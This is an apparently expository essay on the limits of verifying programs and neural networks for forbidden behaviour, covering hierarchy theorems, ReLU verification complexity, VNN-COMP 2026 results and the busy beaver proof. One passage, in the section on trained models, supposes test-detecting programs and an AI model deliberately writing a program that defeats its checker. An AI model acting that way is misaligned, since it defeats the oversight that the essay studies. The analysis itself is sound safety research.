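Chess illustrates why every other problem in EXP reduces to the checking problem. On an n by n board, each square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colors, so there are at most about 13^(n²) positions. A short program can work through all of them to find out whether White can force a win from a given position. Suppose the program does X exactly when the answer is yes, and its deadline is long enough for it to finish. The deadline is enormous, but its number of digits grows only about as fast as n². A checker that judged this program in polynomial time would therefore solve chess on boards of any size in polynomial time.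 The same construction works for every problem in EXP.

If a polynomial-time checker were always right, all of EXP would therefore be in P, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. This holds whether or not P equals NP.

Whether checking is fast depends on how one writes the deadline. If T appears as T tally marks instead of digits, the checker's input is as long as the run, and running the program takes polynomial time. The program is the same, but polynomial time is now measured against a longer input. In practice, the result is harmless when the deadline is a second, because the checker can wait that long, but it is a problem when a short program is meant to run for weeks.

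The proof does not cover checkers that flip coins. Without a deadline, d could make the coins unnecessary by going through every sequence of flips. But 1,000 flips have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for d to get D's verdict before the deadline. If d runs D only once, with flips of its own, it may get a different verdict from the one D actually gives. No known theorem rules out a polynomial-time checker that flips coins and is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. Most theorists expect that any such checker can be replaced by one that uses no coins and is only moderately slower, in which case the limit would apply to checkers that flip coins as well.

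### Programs with little memory

A program confined to m bits of memory must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps, so checking that it never does something amounts to checking that it doesn't do it within 2ᵐ steps. For m = 64, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would need about 585 years to run them, and each additional bit doubles the time.

Pérez-Acle concludes that a finite machine isn't necessarily feasible to check. His corollary is that, for the deadline T = 2ᵐ, every checker that is always right takes time proportional to 2ᵐ on some program whose text is about m bits long. This is correct, but that program is again d, which needs enough memory to run D. If D uses more than m bits, so does d, and the corollary then doesn't cover programs confined to m bits. So 585 years is how long a program with 64 bits of memory has to run before it must have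 repeated a state. Nobody has proved that a clever checker needs anywhere near that long. A proof that checking programs with m bits of memory takes exponential time would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which is still a conjecture.

A second corollary, which holds without reservation, concerns the checker's own memory. Suppose D is always right about programs with m bits of memory and uses only s bits. A program that runs D on the program's own code and then does the opposite of D's answer needs s bits, plus an amount proportional to the length of D. If the total is at most m, this program is among those D must be right about, but D is wrong about it however long D runs. D must therefore use almost m bits or more. Running a program and counting its steps up to 2ᵐ takes about 2m bits, so the simplest method is within about a factor of two of the minimum.

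### Time for memory

When the deadline is short compared with 2ᵐ, a checker can save memory. A program that runs for t steps can write to as many as t memory cells. In the 1970s, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that t/log t cells are enough to reproduce its run. Williams (2025) made the next big improvement in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proving that √(t log t) cells are enough for Turing machines with several tapes. For a run of a trillion steps, log t is about 40. Leaving out constant factors, the older method needs about 25 billion cells and the new one about 6.3 million.

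The method divides the run into blocks of b steps. The machine's behavior during a block depends only on its state at the start and on the few stretches of tape it visits, and each stretch got its contents in an earlier block. The final result is therefore the root of a tree in which each node is computed from the nodes below it. The tree has about t/b levels, and each node holds about b bits. Evaluating it in the obvious way requires storing one node per level, which again takes t/b × b = t bits.

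In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to use the same b bits at every level. Their algorithm adds a multiple of each new value to whatever the memory already holds, rather than writing the value into empty memory, so that it can later restore the old contents. It needs only about log b additional bits for each level, or b + (t/b) · log b bits in total. This sum is smallest when its two parts are about equal, which happens when b is about √(t log t).

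The algorithm saves memory by computing the same blocks over and over, which takes more time. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the running time of Williams's simulation of a t-step program as 2 to the power of a multiple of √(t log t). For a trillion steps, even if that multiple is one, the running time is a number with 1.9 million digits. So the method is no use to a checker that is short of time. It also saves no memory on a program that runs for a trillion steps in a small memory, because copying that memory takes less space.

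Williams's proof also doesn't cover ordinary computers, which can jump to any memory cell, unless the order in which the program visits the cells is easy to compute in advance. Henzinger and colleagues describe a recent OpenAI manuscript that reports simulating such machines in about t^(4/5) memory. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about 4 billion cells for a trillion steps.

Williams's theorem also gives the best proven lower limit on the time needed to check programs that use little memory. Suppose a checker could find out in n^1.9 steps whether a program stops without using more than n bits of memory. Then every problem solvable with n bits could be solved in about n^1.9 steps and so, by Williams's theorem, with roughly n^0.95 bits. But the space hierarchy theorem, the memory counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem, shows that some problems solvable with n bits can't be solved with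 roughly n^0.95 bits. The checker must therefore take at least nearly n² steps. Earlier proofs for problems of this kind gave a limit of only about n log n steps. Even n² is far below the 2ⁿ steps that running the program may take.

### How often a short test fails

These limits concern the worst program for each checker. To illustrate the argument, Pérez-Acle wrote eight checkers, generated a program for each that does the opposite of the checker's verdict, and tried deadlines doubling from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran its program for all T steps of the deadline was right every time and took T + 1 steps. The other seven were wrong about the programs generated against them at every deadline.

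For example, one checker ran the program for T/2 steps, did not observe X and answered "safe", but the program did X at step T/2 + 3. Another found the forbidden instruction in the program's text and answered "unsafe", but the program never did X. The first mistake lets a harmful program through, while the second only blocks a harmless one. A checker that answers "unsafe" whenever it cannot determine whether a program is safe is therefore wrong about its adversary but does no harm.

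One of the seven checkers flipped a coin and scored 0 out of 8, although a fair coin should be right about half the time. The experiments used fixed random seeds, so the adversary could reproduce the flips, which it couldn't have done with real coin flips.

Random programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and half of those did X within the first six steps. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

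These figures are encouraging, but they leave out the programs whose safety Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't settle. A program that does X extremely late is the kind they would fail to settle, so "missed none" refers only to the programs with a known answer. Tests also have to get longer as the programs do. The step by which 99% of the unsafe programs had done X rose from 3 for the shortest programs to 21 for the longest. The Goldbach program passed every test, including one of a million steps that took it past the even number two million.

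### What "most programs" means

Mathematicians have also proved results about typical programs, but these depend heavily on the programming language. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape has a left edge. They showed that a polynomial-time checker can decide whether these machines halt in a share of cases that approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

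The reason is that most of these machines crash. A machine starts at the left edge of the tape, and a random instruction is equally likely to move it left or right, so about half fall off on their first move. As long as a machine keeps entering new states, its moves are as random as coin flips, and such a random walk eventually reaches the edge with probability 1. If there are enough states, the machine will almost certainly fall off before it repeats one. The checker therefore runs the machine until it stops, falls off or repeats a state, which takes at most n + 1 steps, and abstains only if a state repeats. This proof doesn't work on a tape without a left edge.

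*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem *almost decidable* if a procedure can decide it on a recognizable set containing almost all cases. Halting is almost decidable for machines that can fall off the tape, but not for programs in a language that, like Perl, ignores everything after an end marker. For any program p in such a language, a fixed share of longer texts begin with p and the marker, whatever their length. A sound checker that settled almost all long texts would have to settle some of these. One could then find out whether p stops by trying different text after the marker until the checker gave an answer. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

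*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (Calude and Stay, 2008) counts the times at which programs can stop. There are at most 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so they can stop at no more than 2ᴺ different times. Therefore, fewer than one in a million of the first 2^(N+20) steps are times at which any N-bit program stops. To calculate the probability that a program still running will ever stop, Calude and Stay have to assume a probability distribution over running times. Without it, the counting argument allows many programs to stop very late, as long as they share a few stopping times. "Quickly" is also relative, because even for programs of just 100 bits, 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰ steps.

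Very small programs can be much faster to check in practice. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) determined whether each program of up to 84 bits in a simple language halts. They ran each program for up to 100 instructions and proved that those still running would never stop.

### Trained models are neither random nor adversarial

Training selects weights that do well on the developers' data and tests, so a trained neural network isn't a random program. Selection can make a test much less informative. Suppose someone takes Pérez-Acle's random programs with 24 instructions and discards all those that do X within 8 steps. About 0.5% of the remaining programs are unsafe, and repeating the 8-step test would catch none of them, although it originally caught 70% of the unsafe programs. The same thing can happen on a larger scale if developers adjust a model until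 it passes their tests. The test's failure rate on random programs is then a poor guide to its failure rate on the finished model.

A trained network isn't like d either, because ordinary training doesn't put a working copy of the checker into the weights. But a program can defeat a test without such a copy if it can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, with software that detected an emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move.

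In Pérez-Acle's experiments, the adversary's program was only a few hundred characters long, whatever the deadline. An AI model with access to the checker's code and a reason to get X done can write such a program on purpose, so statistics about random programs don't apply to what it writes.

The deadline is rarely a problem for a single forward pass of a network, since a checker can run the pass itself. The limits on speed matter more for agents, which may work for days on one task.

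## How hard is it to check a neural network on all its inputs?

Running a neural network on one input is easy, so the difficulty of checking it comes from the number of inputs. A checker takes a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, and must determine whether f(x) meets the condition for every x in X. An x in X for which f(x) fails the condition is a *counterexample*.

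The most common requirement is *local robustness*. X might contain every image that differs from a given photo of a stop sign by at most ε in each color value, and the condition is that the network labels each one "stop sign". Checkers usually treat the color values as real numbers. This makes X infinite, but it lets them reason about whole ranges of inputs with algebra instead of trying images one by one.

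### A patchwork of linear functions

Each unit in a neural network computes a sum, made up of its weighted inputs and a constant, and then applies a simple function to that sum. The most studied such function is *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which returns the larger of zero and its input. A ReLU unit is "on" if it passes the sum through and "off" if it returns zero. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore *piecewise linear*, with one piece for each on/off pattern that occurs. With n units, there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns.

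Consider a network with three units. Its input x is a car's distance from the center of its lane, from −1 meter (left) to 1 meter (right):

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), c = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output c is an alarm signal, and the requirement is that it stays below 0.5. A checker can go through all eight patterns. In four of them c is off, so the output is 0. The other four need more work:

- If a is on and b is off, c = x − 1, which reaches 0.5 only at x = 1.5, outside the allowed range.
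- If a is off and b is on, c = −x − 1, which reaches 0.5 only at x = −1.5, also outside the range.
- If a and b are both on or both off, x must be 0. Then a + b − 1 = −1, so c can't be on.

Each pattern of active and inactive ReLU units gives a *linear program*, a set of linear inequalities, and a checker can find out in polynomial time whether it has a solution. If none of these programs has a solution, there is no counterexample, and the checker can certify the network. But there can be too many patterns to check one by one. The networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have only 300 ReLU units each, which allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

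### Finding a violation is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks with linear conditions. That is, the problem is in NP, and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time.

To show membership in NP, the on/off pattern can serve as the certificate. It takes n bits to write down, and the checker can then solve the linear program for that pattern. The counterexample itself is a more obvious certificate, but its real numbers can have endlessly many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that guessing such numbers works only with a limit on their length, which the earlier argument had not established. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves this limit directly and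 extends the result to all piecewise linear units.

The other half of the proof starts from *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a set, where a clause looks like "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can test this clause with one unit, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). The unit returns 1 when the clause is false, which happens only for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

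The network must also exclude values between 0 and 1. For each variable x, it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms. An input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0 is therefore a solution of the 3-SAT problem. A fast way to find counterexamples would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

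This network has a single layer of ReLU units. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one layer and simple conditions, so limiting a network's depth doesn't make it easy to check.

This limit is weaker than the one for programs with a deadline, because it depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. A violation always has a short certificate, but certifying that there is none is coNP-complete, so if NP differs from coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks also have behavior that no polynomial-time inspection of their weights can detect.

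Checking a network on all its inputs is hard because 3-SAT reduces to it, so no polynomial-time method works for every network unless P = NP. The number of linear pieces alone doesn't prove this. A network that computes |x₁| + … + |xₙ| has 2ⁿ pieces, but its maximum is easy to find by maximizing each term separately. This is a counterexample to the argument in *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) that a sound and complete checker has to reason about every piece and that the number of pieces grows too fast.

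### Fast bounds that may be too loose

The fastest way to check all inputs at once is *interval bound propagation*. The checker starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the lane example, x lies between −1 and 1, so a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The checker therefore bounds a + b − 1 between −1 and 1, and c between 0 and 1. It abstains because the upper bound on c is above 0.5, although c is always 0.

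The bound is loose because the calculation treats a and b as independent, even though both depend on x. It allows a = 1 and b = 1 together, which would require the car to be a meter to the right and a meter to the left at the same time. In a deep network, each layer adds to this error, and the final ranges can become too wide to be useful.

*Linear bound propagation* bounds a and b by linear functions of the input x. For x between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. Similarly, b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives a + b ≤ 1. The input to c is then at most 0, so c is 0, and the checker certifies the network without looking at any pattern.

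These bounds are still approximate. At x = 0 they allow a to be as large as 0.5, while its true value is 0. Tools can tighten them by adjusting the lines. For example, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph of ReLU, so every such slope gives a sound lower bound, and a tool can search for the one that gives the best result.

### Splitting until the bounds are tight

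A *branch and bound* checker splits the problem when its bounds are too loose. It might split the inputs by whether one ReLU unit is on or off, or cut the range of an input in half. It then calculates new bounds for each part and splits again where necessary.

In the lane example, one split on the sign of x is enough, even with interval bounds. If x ≥ 0, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so a + b − 1 is at most 0 and c is 0. The case x ≤ 0 is the same with a and b exchanged. The checker examines two cases instead of eight patterns.

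With enough time, this method is complete for ReLU networks, because it can compute exact bounds once it has fixed the state of every unit. In the worst case it still has to consider about 2ⁿ cases. In practice, even complete tools abstain when they reach a time limit before finishing.

Katz and colleagues' tool, also called Reluplex, postpones splitting. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, corrects these violations as it goes, and splits only where necessary. Newer tools run linear bound propagation on graphics processors and can examine many cases at once. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents a further technique that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the remaining input range. *The 6th International Verification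 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that this technique can more than halve the running time on some control problems.

### What the best tools solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural-network checkers, which run on cloud computers of equal cost with a time limit for each task. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools on the 3,373 tasks of the regular track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 tasks (94%), proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

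The share of tasks solved varies widely between groups. About a third of all tasks concern tiny text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. It solved 91% of the remaining tasks. The table gives its results on seven other groups.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
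| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be certifiable, mostly hard cases | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much the tools have improved. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task. Four tools also solved all 100 tasks that encoded 3-SAT problems, with up to 100 variables, as networks. So an NP-complete problem can be practical to solve at moderate sizes.

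The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check. The tasks for VGG16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and a small change to the input can leave most units in a known state, so the checker has few cases to split. Difficulty also depends on the number of input values. Several tools solved every task for a group of networks that take only two input numbers, though these networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. With two inputs, a checker can cover a square of possible inputs by cutting it into smaller squares, but it can't do this for an image with 3,072 color values.

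The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that ran without a graphics processor, suggest how much splitting adds. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the input to bring the output closer to a violation. If that fails, it tries linear bounds once, without splitting, and gives no answer if they don't yield a proof. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because the people who proposed some of the image tasks had removed those that simple bounds could prove.

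### How far to trust a verdict

The competition checks a counterexample by running the network on it, but it accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer tasks, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. A false proof there would be hard to expose, because the people who proposed these tasks had mostly removed the ones with counterexamples that a standard attack could find. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported verdicts on other tasks. Its 200 proofs may be right, but the competition provides little evidence for them.

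NeuralSAT, which came fourth, also made errors and received 94 penalties for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved tasks, received none. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to supply proofs of their positive verdicts, which a simpler program could check.

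A correct proof may still apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many tools model the network with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. If an output is extremely close to the boundary between two labels, rounding may give the running program a different label from the idealized network's.

A proof also covers only the inputs in X. If an image has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, and each value may change by at most one level in either direction, a robustness proof covers up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, far more than anyone could test. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, and a proof about one photo of a stop sign doesn't apply to a photo of a different stop sign. The requirements that cover a system's entire operating range, such as those for some of the controllers,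 apply to networks with only a few inputs.

### From small classifiers to language models

The vision transformers are the networks in the competition most similar to current language models, which are also *transformers*. A transformer contains *attention* layers, which determine how much each part of the input influences every other part. To make the task manageable, the α,β-CROWN team used models with only two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts that compute attention in parallel). These models classify about 60% of test images correctly.

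OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGG16 and over two million times as many as the vision transformers. Some open models released since then have about a trillion, but the developers of most leading models don't publish their sizes.

Transformers are hard to check partly because of their size, and partly because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the network isn't piecewise linear. Knowing which units are on no longer reduces the question to a linear program, and the tools must split curved functions into pieces and approximate each piece. Researchers are working on bounds for large GPT models, for example in *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen that Ladner and colleagues cite.

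It is also unclear what X should be for a language model. The competition's text tasks avoid the question by checking two classifiers instead, each with 128 hidden units. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives 30 numbers from that list. One of the classifiers is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The checker takes the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662.

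A proof of this kind does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody included may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

### When a transformer can run any program

Some idealized transformers are *Turing-complete*, which means that they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved this in 2021 for transformers that calculate with unlimited precision and can produce output of any length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer needs much less precision if it writes down intermediate steps and reads them again. The number of digits then only has to grow with the logarithm of the length of the text. Such transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps is polynomial in the length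 of the input. They are Turing-complete only if the text can grow without limit, because it serves as their memory.

For these idealized models, questions such as "does it ever produce the word *delete*?" are undecidable, as they are for programs in general. Agarwal notes that this doesn't apply to the language models people actually use, which have finite precision and a fixed *context window*, the maximum amount of text they can process at once. She concludes that the relevant limit for them is the NP-hardness of checking ReLU networks.

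This is roughly right for a single forward pass. A prompt that triggers a forbidden output is a short certificate of a violation, and finding one is still NP-hard in general for networks and prompts of growing size. The 3-SAT encoding becomes simpler, because each token can stand for true or false, with no values in between to exclude. Like the other hardness results, this one applies only to the worst case.

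Longer outputs can make the problem harder. Suppose a model drops the oldest token from its window whenever it adds a new one, and always picks the most likely next token. Its next token depends only on the window's contents, so the model is a program with limited memory. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the model ever produces a certain word, but this problem is in PSPACE and may be harder than any problem in NP.

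An agent that can read and write files has no such fixed limit on its memory. The file acts as the tape of a Turing machine, and the model only has to follow a finite table of rules, such as "in state 3, if the file shows a 1, write a 0 and move to the next entry". In 2023 Dale Schuurmans demonstrated this by connecting Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model, to an external memory. Without any change to its weights, the model simulated a *universal* Turing machine, which can run any Turing machine's program.

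If storage is unlimited, no procedure can determine for all initial file contents whether such an agent will ever stop, even though each forward pass is finite. A real disk is finite, which makes the question decidable in principle, but exhaustive search is still infeasible. A checker may still be able to certify that the ordinary software around the model provides no way to do certain things, as with the sealed interpreter that never sends email.

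## How can a checker certify a program without running it to the end?

A checker can certify a program that runs for a trillion steps, or forever, if it has a short argument that covers all the steps at once. No procedure finds such an argument for every safe program, so a sound checker that always stops must abstain on some of them. Such a checker can be fast because its running time depends mainly on the length of the program and the argument, not on how long the program runs.

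### One argument for all the steps

The program below moves n coins, one at a time, from pile a to pile b. If pile b does not contain n coins at the end, the program does the forbidden thing X. The number n can be zero or any positive whole number.

```
a = n
b = 0
while a > 0:
    a = a - 1
    b = b + 1
if b ≠ n: do X
```

A *loop invariant* is a statement that is true when the program reaches the loop and stays true after every round. Here "a + b = n, and a is at least 0" is an invariant. It holds at the start, when a is n and b is 0. Each round takes one coin from a and adds one to b, so the sum stays the same. A round only happens if a is above 0, so a never becomes negative. When the loop ends, a is neither above nor below 0, so a is 0 and b is n. The program therefore doesn't do X. This argument is equally short for n = 3 and n = 10³⁰.

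The invariant doesn't show that the loop ends, so the checker also needs a *ranking function*, which assigns a whole number to each state of the loop, never goes below 0 and falls in every round. In this program, a can serve as the ranking function. It starts at n and falls by 1 each round, so the loop ends after n rounds. The values have to be whole numbers because a quantity that halves in every round can keep falling forever.

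Invariants also work for programs that never end. Suppose a program starts with x = 0, repeatedly adds 2 to x, and does X if x is ever odd. The invariant "x is even" certifies that the program never does X. A server's main loop should also run forever, but a ranking function for the work on each request can certify that every request gets an answer.

Every safe program has an invariant that rules out X: "the program is in one of the states it can reach". This doesn't help the checker, because finding out whether any of those states leads to X is the original problem. The checker needs an invariant that it can test. For the Goldbach program, a candidate is "every even number so far was the sum of two primes". This is true at the start, but nobody can show that it stays true after the next round, since the earlier numbers don't tell us whether the next one is also the sum of two primes.

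### Finding invariants automatically

In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general method for finding invariants, which they called *abstract interpretation*. The checker works through the program using rough descriptions of the values instead of the values themselves. Each description must include every value that could occur, and the simplest descriptions are intervals. Bound propagation applies the same idea to neural networks, but ordinary programs have loops, which need an extra step.

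Suppose a program fills a table of a trillion cells, numbered from 0. It starts with i = 0 and, as long as i is below a trillion, writes to cell i and adds 1 to i. It must never write outside the table.

The checker starts with the interval from 0 to 0 for i. After one round, i may be 0 or 1, so the interval grows to 0–1. Continuing like this would take a trillion rounds, so when the checker finds that the upper end is growing, it removes the upper limit, a shortcut called *widening*. The interval is now "0 or more", and another round doesn't change it, so "i is at least 0" is an invariant. The program writes only when i is also below a trillion, so after going through the loop two or three times, the checker has certified that all trillion writes are inside the table.

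The same checker raises a false alarm on the coin program. For n = 10, it can establish only that a lies between 0 and 10 and that b is at least 0. When the loop ends, a is 0, but the interval for b still includes numbers other than 10, so the checker abstains. The program's safety depends on the sum of a and b, which separate intervals can't express. A checker that also tracks linear equations between variables would find a + b = 10 and certify the program. It would be slower, though, and would still abstain on programs whose safety depends on, say, a product.

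No choice of descriptions removes all false alarms. Pérez-Acle shows that a description is exact only if it never lumps a safe program together with an unsafe one. If a checker could compute exact descriptions for all programs and recognize the ones that mean "safe", it could decide whether any program is safe, which is impossible.

### Letting the author supply the proof

Testing an invariant is often much easier than finding one. George Necula used this difference in *proof-carrying code*, which he proposed in 1997. A programmer sends a program with a proof that it follows the recipient's safety rules. For the coin program, the programmer would send the invariant and a proof that it is true at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it rules out X at the end.

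The recipient's checker works out these three statements from the program itself and then tests the proof. If it took the statements from the author, the author could send a valid proof about some other program. With this precaution, the recipient doesn't have to trust the author or the network. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the test fails or the altered program also follows the rules.

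Most Linux computers run a checker of this kind. Linux lets users with the right permissions load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can, for example, filter network traffic. An error in the kernel can crash the machine or expose all its data, so before loading a program, the kernel checks that the program ends and uses only permitted memory.

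Without requiring a proof, the eBPF checker follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the range of each value, much like an interval analysis. It rejects the program if it can't establish safety, or if it has examined a million instructions without finishing. Until 2019 it rejected every program with a loop. Pérez-Acle cites it as an example of a deployed checker that has to reject some safe programs. If the checker can't establish that an index stays below 10, programmers learn to add a test just before the access, even if the test is redundant.

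A checker that uses a sound method can still accept an unsafe program if the checker's own code has a bug. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul gained full control of a Linux machine through an error in the eBPF checker's range calculations. The checker calculated too narrow a range, so it accepted a program that could write outside its memory.

### 133 million machines that never stop

The most thorough use of these methods on a whole class of programs is the proof of the fifth busy beaver value, S(5). This is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and the symbols 0 and 1 can take before it stops, starting on a tape full of 0s. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum required showing that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops.

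*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Busy Beaver Challenge certified programs without running them to the end. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the instructions of a five-state machine. The project filled in an instruction only when the machine reached it, and treated machines that differ only in the names of their states as one. This left 181,385,789 machines.

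It then ran a series of *deciders* on them. A decider is a procedure that always stops and returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". If one decider returned "unknown" for a machine, it ran the next one on that machine.

The simplest decider looks for loops, and one of the machines it settles has these instructions:

| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, go right, state B | Stop |
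| B | Write 1, go left, state B | Write 1, go left, state C |
| C | Write 0, go right, state D | Write 0, go right, state C |
| D | Write 1, go left, state E | Write 1, go right, state E |
| E | Write 1, go left, state A | Write 0, go left, state E |

The machine starts in state A on cell 0. After 13 steps it is in state D on cell 1. This cell, all the cells to its right and the two cells to its left contain 0. In the next eight steps, the machine writes three 1s, turns them back into 0s and arrives in state D on cell 3. Again, this cell, everything to its right and the two cells to its left contain 0. The following eight steps must therefore be the same, two cells further to the right, and so on forever. The machine stops only if it reads a 1 in state A, which never happens in these eight steps, so it never stops.

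This argument uses an invariant that holds every eight steps. The decider records the state and the symbol at each step and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. Both occurrences must start with the machine at the furthest point it has reached on one side of the tape. The decider can't wait for the machine to return to exactly the same position, because the machine keeps moving right. In this example, the first 29 steps are enough to find the pattern. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a machine with this pattern repeats the sequence forever.

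The table shows how many machines each method settled.

| Method | Never halts | Halts |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Short windows of tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 | 0 |
| Testing certificates found in advance | 40 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
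| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

The second method is a form of abstract interpretation. It records only windows, each consisting of the machine's state, the current symbol and a few cells on either side. When the machine moves right, a new cell enters the window, and the decider tries every symbol there that is consistent with the windows recorded so far. Only finitely many windows exist, so the set of recorded windows eventually stops growing. If none of them makes the machine halt, the machine never halts. If one does, the decider returns "unknown", because the real machine may never reach that window.

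For 40 machines, the project separated finding a certificate from checking it, as proof-carrying code does. Each certificate describes a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point. The machine can't leave this set, and it never stops in any of the situations in it. Some certificates took weeks of computing to find, but they are easy to check.

The last 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which is too many for any decider that follows a machine step by step. Each repetition of the loop takes more than eight billion steps.

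In 2024 a contributor with the pseudonym mxdys put all of this into a proof for Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The proof contains the deciders, shows that their answers are correct, and runs them on all the machines. Coq can check it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq only has to read the 121-line file that contains the theorem and its definitions. An earlier attempt, a program Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, left only 43 machines unsettled, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code, and others found it hard to tell whether its answers were right.

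### Where six-state machines resist

The six-state case requires determining whether each of about 33 billion Turing machines halts. In 2025, Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 that were still undecided. Some of these may halt, but only after too many steps to simulate. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos.

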